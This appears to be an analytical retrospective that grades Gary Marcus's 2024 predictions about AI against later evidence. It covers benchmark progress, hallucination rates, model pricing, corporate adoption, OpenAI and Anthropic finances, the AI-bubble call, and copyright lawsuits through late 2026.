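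Progress is less clear on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving on these tasks too. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

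Tests on everyday work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal figures that OpenAI and Google had published. Models had an 80% success rate on tasks lasting about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

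Graders have to judge a prediction about 2024 by what existed on 31 December of that year. But whether an advance was "massive" depends partly on what it led to, so later results can help them decide. A commenter on Habryka's critique listed ways in which reasoning models might not matter much for AGI, including that they might scale badly or fail to generalise beyond problems with checkable answers. By late 2026 the first worry looks wrong, although bigger base models and other improvements also contributed to the progress. The second is still partly justified. The later evidence therefore strengthens the case against Marcus's prediction of "no massive advance", but also supports his view that the gains were uneven.

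### Hallucinations

Habryka and Marcus agreed that nobody had a robust solution to hallucinations in 2024, and test results support this. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model the company had released by the end of 2024, hallucinated on about 16% of the questions in PersonQA, an in-house test of facts about people.

OpenAI's next reasoning models hallucinated more often than their predecessors. In April 2025, the company reported hallucination rates of 33% for the released version of o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. So the technique behind the big gains in maths and programming didn't make models reliably truthful. OpenAI described hallucination as an ongoing area of research.

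That August, Marcus wrote that GPT-5 still hallucinated. He also passed on a complaint from the psychologist Jonathan Shedler about Grok's summary of his well-known paper on the efficacy of psychodynamic therapy. The summary stated the opposite of the paper's conclusion and gave the main study's effect size as 0.33. The real figure was 0.97, and 0.33 appears nowhere in the paper.

Marcus never defined "robust". A reasonable standard is that people can rely on a model's answers without checking them, on subjects its developer didn't specifically test, and that this remains true when the next model comes out. A model could meet this standard by answering correctly or by responding "I don't know".

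Solving hallucinations would take a very low error rate, because the chance of at least one error grows with the length of an answer. If a report contains 50 factual statements and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, the chance that all 50 are true is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so roughly two such reports in five would contain a false statement. A model with the 16% error rate measured on PersonQA would almost never get through 50 statements without a mistake.

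The evidence from late 2026 is less direct, because it concerns failed tasks, and a model can fail a task without stating anything false. It still suggests that people have to check the work. In the company figures Naam used, models failed one time in five on tasks that would take a person nine to 16 minutes.

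## Did the business and legal predictions come true?

Marcus got more right about business in 2024 than Habryka gave him credit for. Prices fell sharply, OpenAI could not protect its lead for long, and corporate use of AI was still modest by the best official count. But the developers lost heavily instead of making the modest profits he predicted. His bubble prediction was wrong, and most of the copyright trouble he forecast came after 2024.

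### Prices and moats

AI developers charge by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word, and charge more for the tokens a model generates (output) than for those it receives (input). To get a single price for each model, lhl assumed three input tokens for every output token. GPT-4 launched at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, so its blended price was (3 × $30 + $60) ÷ 4, or $37.50. By late 2024, GPT-4o cost $4.40 on the same basis, 88% less.

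Part of that fall came before 2024, since GPT-4 Turbo had already cut the blended price to $15 in November 2023, four months before Marcus posted his list. The remaining drop, from $15 to $4.40, is still a cut of 71%.

Competitors charged less. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $2.20 and Amazon's Nova Pro $1.40. Companies hosting Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, charged between 20 and 27 cents. lhl described the competition in China and among hosts of open models as cut-throat, with companies selling at a loss to win customers. That is a price war, and Marcus never said that OpenAI had to be part of it.

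Customers who wanted the best model available at the end of 2024 still paid about as much as before. o1-preview cost $26.25, six times as much as GPT-4o and only 30% less than GPT-4 did at launch. That price understates the bill, because OpenAI charges for a reasoning model's intermediate steps as output. Customers who were satisfied with 2023's level of quality paid a fraction of the old price. Marcus expected prices to fall because everyone's models would be equally good, and they did fall where that was true.

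Price competition has continued. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic lost about $600 million of revenue to price cuts on new models and contractual discounts, compared with the previous quarter. Nolan (2026), citing the company's updated prospectus in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, suggested that rivals' price cuts may have contributed to the loss. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, so the cuts have not hurt it much so far.

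On moats, Habryka's main objection was that the same companies kept leading. They still lead, but their order has changed. Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that a year later it was $17 billion, against $10 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic had also overtaken OpenAI in valuation by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. It did so even though OpenAI had a long head start and the industry's best-known product. This is good evidence for Marcus's view, although it came well after the year he was forecasting.

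Newcomers face a much higher barrier. lhl thought the moat lay in capital, distribution, product development, execution and "gobs" of computing power. Anthropic has since committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Very few companies could match that, and some that could are the labs' own suppliers. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia unveiled new models and Amazon shares rose on the launch of a model that anyone can download, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

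Marcus was mostly right that the leading developers had little moat against one another. They did have a moat against everyone else, consisting largely of money, so he was mostly wrong if the word is taken in that sense.

### Corporate adoption

Habryka argued that companies were taking up AI about as fast as any technology in US history. Marcus replied that trials don't count as adoption. They disagreed partly because Habryka was talking about speed, while "modest" more naturally describes a level, and adoption can rise quickly and still be low.

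The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI in producing goods or services. In September 2023, 3.7% said yes, and by February 2024 the share was 5.4%. A commenter under Habryka's critique quoted a review of surveys that put growth in the Census figures at 78.4% a year. Even at that very fast rate, the share would rise from 3.7% to only 6.6% after a year, or about one business in fifteen.

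The Census figure could be too low or too high. It counts a five-person shop the same as a large corporation and can miss an employee who drafts emails with ChatGPT, so it probably understates use in big companies. But it also covers every kind of AI, and a business can answer yes because of a single small use. Even if the true share were two or three times as high, "modest" would be fair. Marcus deserves most of the credit that Habryka refused him here.

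As evidence, Habryka said that every company was rushing to put AI into its products. One commenter, who had been looking for stocks to bet against, found that nearly every company AI seemed likely to hurt was advertising its own AI transformation. But such announcements are easy to make, and Marcus's objection applies fully to them. Individuals did take up ChatGPT extraordinarily quickly, as Marcus wrote in August 2024, but his prediction was about companies.

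The prediction wasn't bold, though. Morrone (2024) noted in *Copyright is AI's new battlefield*, an Axios newsletter from January 2, that even Bill Gates, who expected a technology boom later in the decade, thought mass adoption might be two years away. Morrone also wrote that business leaders were hoping to get past the pilot phase.

It seems unlikely that most of the businesses that adopted AI in 2024 have given it up. The ideal test would follow those businesses and count how many still use it. The Census share had risen to 9.7% by August 2025, which rules out a general retreat up to then. Sales are a cruder test, because new customers can hide the departure of old ones, but new customers alone are unlikely to explain OpenAI's growth. Its revenue from all customers was $3.7 billion in the whole of 2024. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it took in $10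 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and that most of its revenue now comes from businesses. Businesses therefore seem to spend more with OpenAI in one quarter than all its customers did in 2024.

Adoption was modest in 2024 but no longer is. Marcus now puts more weight on returns. The title of a post in his newsletter's October 2026 archive quotes a study that found it "very difficult" to identify measurable financial effects from spending on AI, and Marcus (2026) calls it yet another study pointing in the same direction. He may be right about that, but a company can use a tool for years without being able to show what it gained, so weak returns do not make a prediction about adoption correct.

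### Profits, with and without Nvidia

Habryka counted profits across the whole industry and pointed out that Nvidia alone was earning more than OpenAI and Anthropic spent. Nvidia's net profit was about $73 billion in its financial year to January 2025, so if Nvidia counts, the prediction of "modest profits" is plainly false.

Marcus's exclusion of Nvidia fits his wording, since "split 7-10 ways" makes little sense if the profits belong to one chip maker. It also fits his reasoning, because a company that sells chips to every side in a price war can do very well while its customers struggle. Habryka was thinking of investors, and he has a point, because anyone who read the list as advice to avoid AI shares would have missed one of the decade's great stock market gains.

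But without Nvidia, Marcus's prediction was too optimistic. OpenAI's audited accounts show an operating loss of $8.8 billion for 2024, according to *OpenAI去年烧钱340亿美元，预计净亏损385亿，亏损额同比扩大近8倍*, a Chinese report by 赵 based on the Financial Times. OpenAI lost about $2.40 for every dollar of revenue. Marcus had cited a $5 billion estimate of that loss in his essay for Wired.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating result |
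|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | −$8.8 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $13 billion | −$20.9 billion |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | +$974 million |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | −$567 million |

Net losses are a poor guide to these businesses. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, first reported that OpenAI had lost about $38.5 billion in 2025. Most of it was an accounting charge. Before OpenAI restructured, its accounts treated investors' convertible interests as debts, which grew as the company became more valuable. 赵 puts the loss at about $8 billion without this and other non-cash items. Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 also came mostly from the rising value of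 its convertible notes.

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was 109% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from 150% in the second, while Anthropic made a profit of 15% of revenue on a similar basis. OpenAI's adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Anthropic's unadjusted loss came mainly from expensive short-term contracts for computing power, and it also booked $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' charitable donations.

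Williams (2026) notes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the spring of 2026. The profit was 8% of revenue, which fits the word "modest". But this was one company's profit for one quarter in 2026, and the prediction was that seven to ten companies would share profits in 2024. Williams also notes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to cover its spending commitments, so the profit may not last.

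Marcus was right that selling models would not be very lucrative in 2024, and that was the more useful half of his prediction. But the prediction was wrong if taken literally. A forecast of "heavy losses" would have been both bolder and correct.

### The bubble call

By August 2024 Marcus no longer expected even modest profits to keep the industry going. He had just sent Wired an essay headed "The Generative AI Bubble Will Collapse in 2025", but in his newsletter he regretted sending it: "Clearly, I got the year wrong." He wrote that the collapse was "days or weeks" away, then a few lines later said less specifically that it was likely before the end of the calendar year.

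Marcus specified that he meant a financial collapse. He said generative AI itself would survive, but investors might put in less money, and companies worth billions might fold or be broken up and sold.

That autumn OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The round later led Marcus to admit he had been wrong about investors. The published Wired essay had criticized a valuation of more than $80 billion as out of line with the company's losses.

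The original date of 2025 was wrong too. The Wired essay, as quoted in *The Generative A.I. Grouch*, said OpenAI would be in serious trouble unless it produced an advance worthy of the name GPT-5 before the end of 2025, and that the whole field might then go bust. Marcus judged that the GPT-5 released in August 2025 was not such an advance. His condition for a collapse was therefore met, but in early 2026 investors put another $122 billion into OpenAI at a valuation of $730 billion, not counting the new money. OpenAI's value would have to fall by almost 80% to return to its October 2024 level.

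Marcus was right about the losses, and if anything he underestimated them. But he wrongly expected them to frighten investors away soon. People who buy shares in a company like OpenAI are betting on what it might earn in ten years, and another year of losses is little evidence about that. The *Grouch* post made the related objection at the time that if no developer has a moat, models may become a cheap commodity, which could burst a bubble without making the products less useful.

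In November 2026 it briefly looked as if the collapse had come. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had reached a record on 6 October, but on 5 November AI shares fell steeply and the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 5.5%. The Associated Press's *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) attributed the fall to expensive borrowing, which threatened the construction of data centres, and to the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, which raised the possibility that governments would pause construction. Marcus wrote the same day that the bubble "may finally have popped".

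Then Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and the market fell further. By 20 November the S&P 500 had lost about $8 trillion, more than 11% of its peak value, according to *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, and the index regained about $3 trillion in a day. ABC News' *'Gut check'* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq ended the month down only about 2.7%, and that the S&P 500 was still up 8% for the year. AI shares rose again on 1 December.

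A fall of 11% is a market correction, much smaller than the collapse Marcus described in 2024. Investors were clearly nervous about whether the spending on AI would pay off, which Marcus has long questioned. But part of the fall concerned Nvidia's leadership, and Marcus wrote of the Huang affair that "none of this was on my bingo card". Meanwhile, Nvidia's quarterly revenue had passed $100 billion for the first time. If a crash does follow, it will come at least two years later than he predicted.

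### Copyright

Marcus based his copyright forecast on image experiments he ran with Reid Southen on Midjourney, a leading image generator, and OpenAI's software. A request for an Italian plumber produced Nintendo's Mario, he told the Los Angeles Times in *The AI industry has a battle-tested plan to keep using our content*. The pictures don't show where they came from, so a user could infringe copyright without knowing it. Marcus expected the owners of such characters to "take an interest". After the New York Times sued OpenAI, he also guessed that "none of this can easily be fixed", a line Werdmuller highlighted.

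The developers' main defence was fair use, a US legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the new use transforms the original and whether it damages the original's market. The developers also argued that near copies were rare and fixable.

No US court decided in 2024 whether training a generative model is fair use, though many people had expected the courts to settle the question quickly. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, had told Axios that copyright owners were lining up to hit generative AI like a piñata, and that 2024 was likely to be "the year we find out whether there is money inside". More newspapers, authors and record companies sued during the year.

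The first such rulings came in June 2025, and they mostly favoured the developers. William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, held that Anthropic's use of books for training was fair use but that its collection of pirated copies was not. Two days later his colleague Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but warned that authors might win other cases if they showed that AI-written books were flooding the market and displacing theirs.

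Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over the pirated books. Machine Heart's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation* still described the settlement as pending in June 2026. The amount was slightly more than Anthropic's revenue for the quarter in which it agreed to pay, but a year later the company was earning that much in about eight days.

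Disney and Universal, which own many famous characters, sued Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures much like the ones Marcus and Southen had published eighteen months earlier. Marcus was right about what kind of legal trouble was coming and who would bring it. He was too early if he meant that it would seriously hurt the industry in 2024. So far it has cost developers money but hasn't stopped them.

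The New York Times case, which prompted his forecast, is still open. Both sides want the judge to decide as much as possible by summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. The US government has backed OpenAI and Microsoft, arguing that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. In October 2026, the Times and the other news publishers replied with a 76-page brief. It argues that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them to answer users' questions is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers have also asked the judge to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT conversation logs.

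The judge could rule one way on training the models and another on reproducing web pages in their answers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, offered a brief supporting neither side, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The foundation argues that training the models was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't.

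The publishers are suing over 10.8 million works. US law normally sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work, so if the publishers won on every work and the court counted each article separately, OpenAI and Microsoft would owe at least $8.1 billion. That is less than OpenAI now takes in each quarter, but it would still be a serious bill for a company that loses more than a dollar on each dollar of sales.
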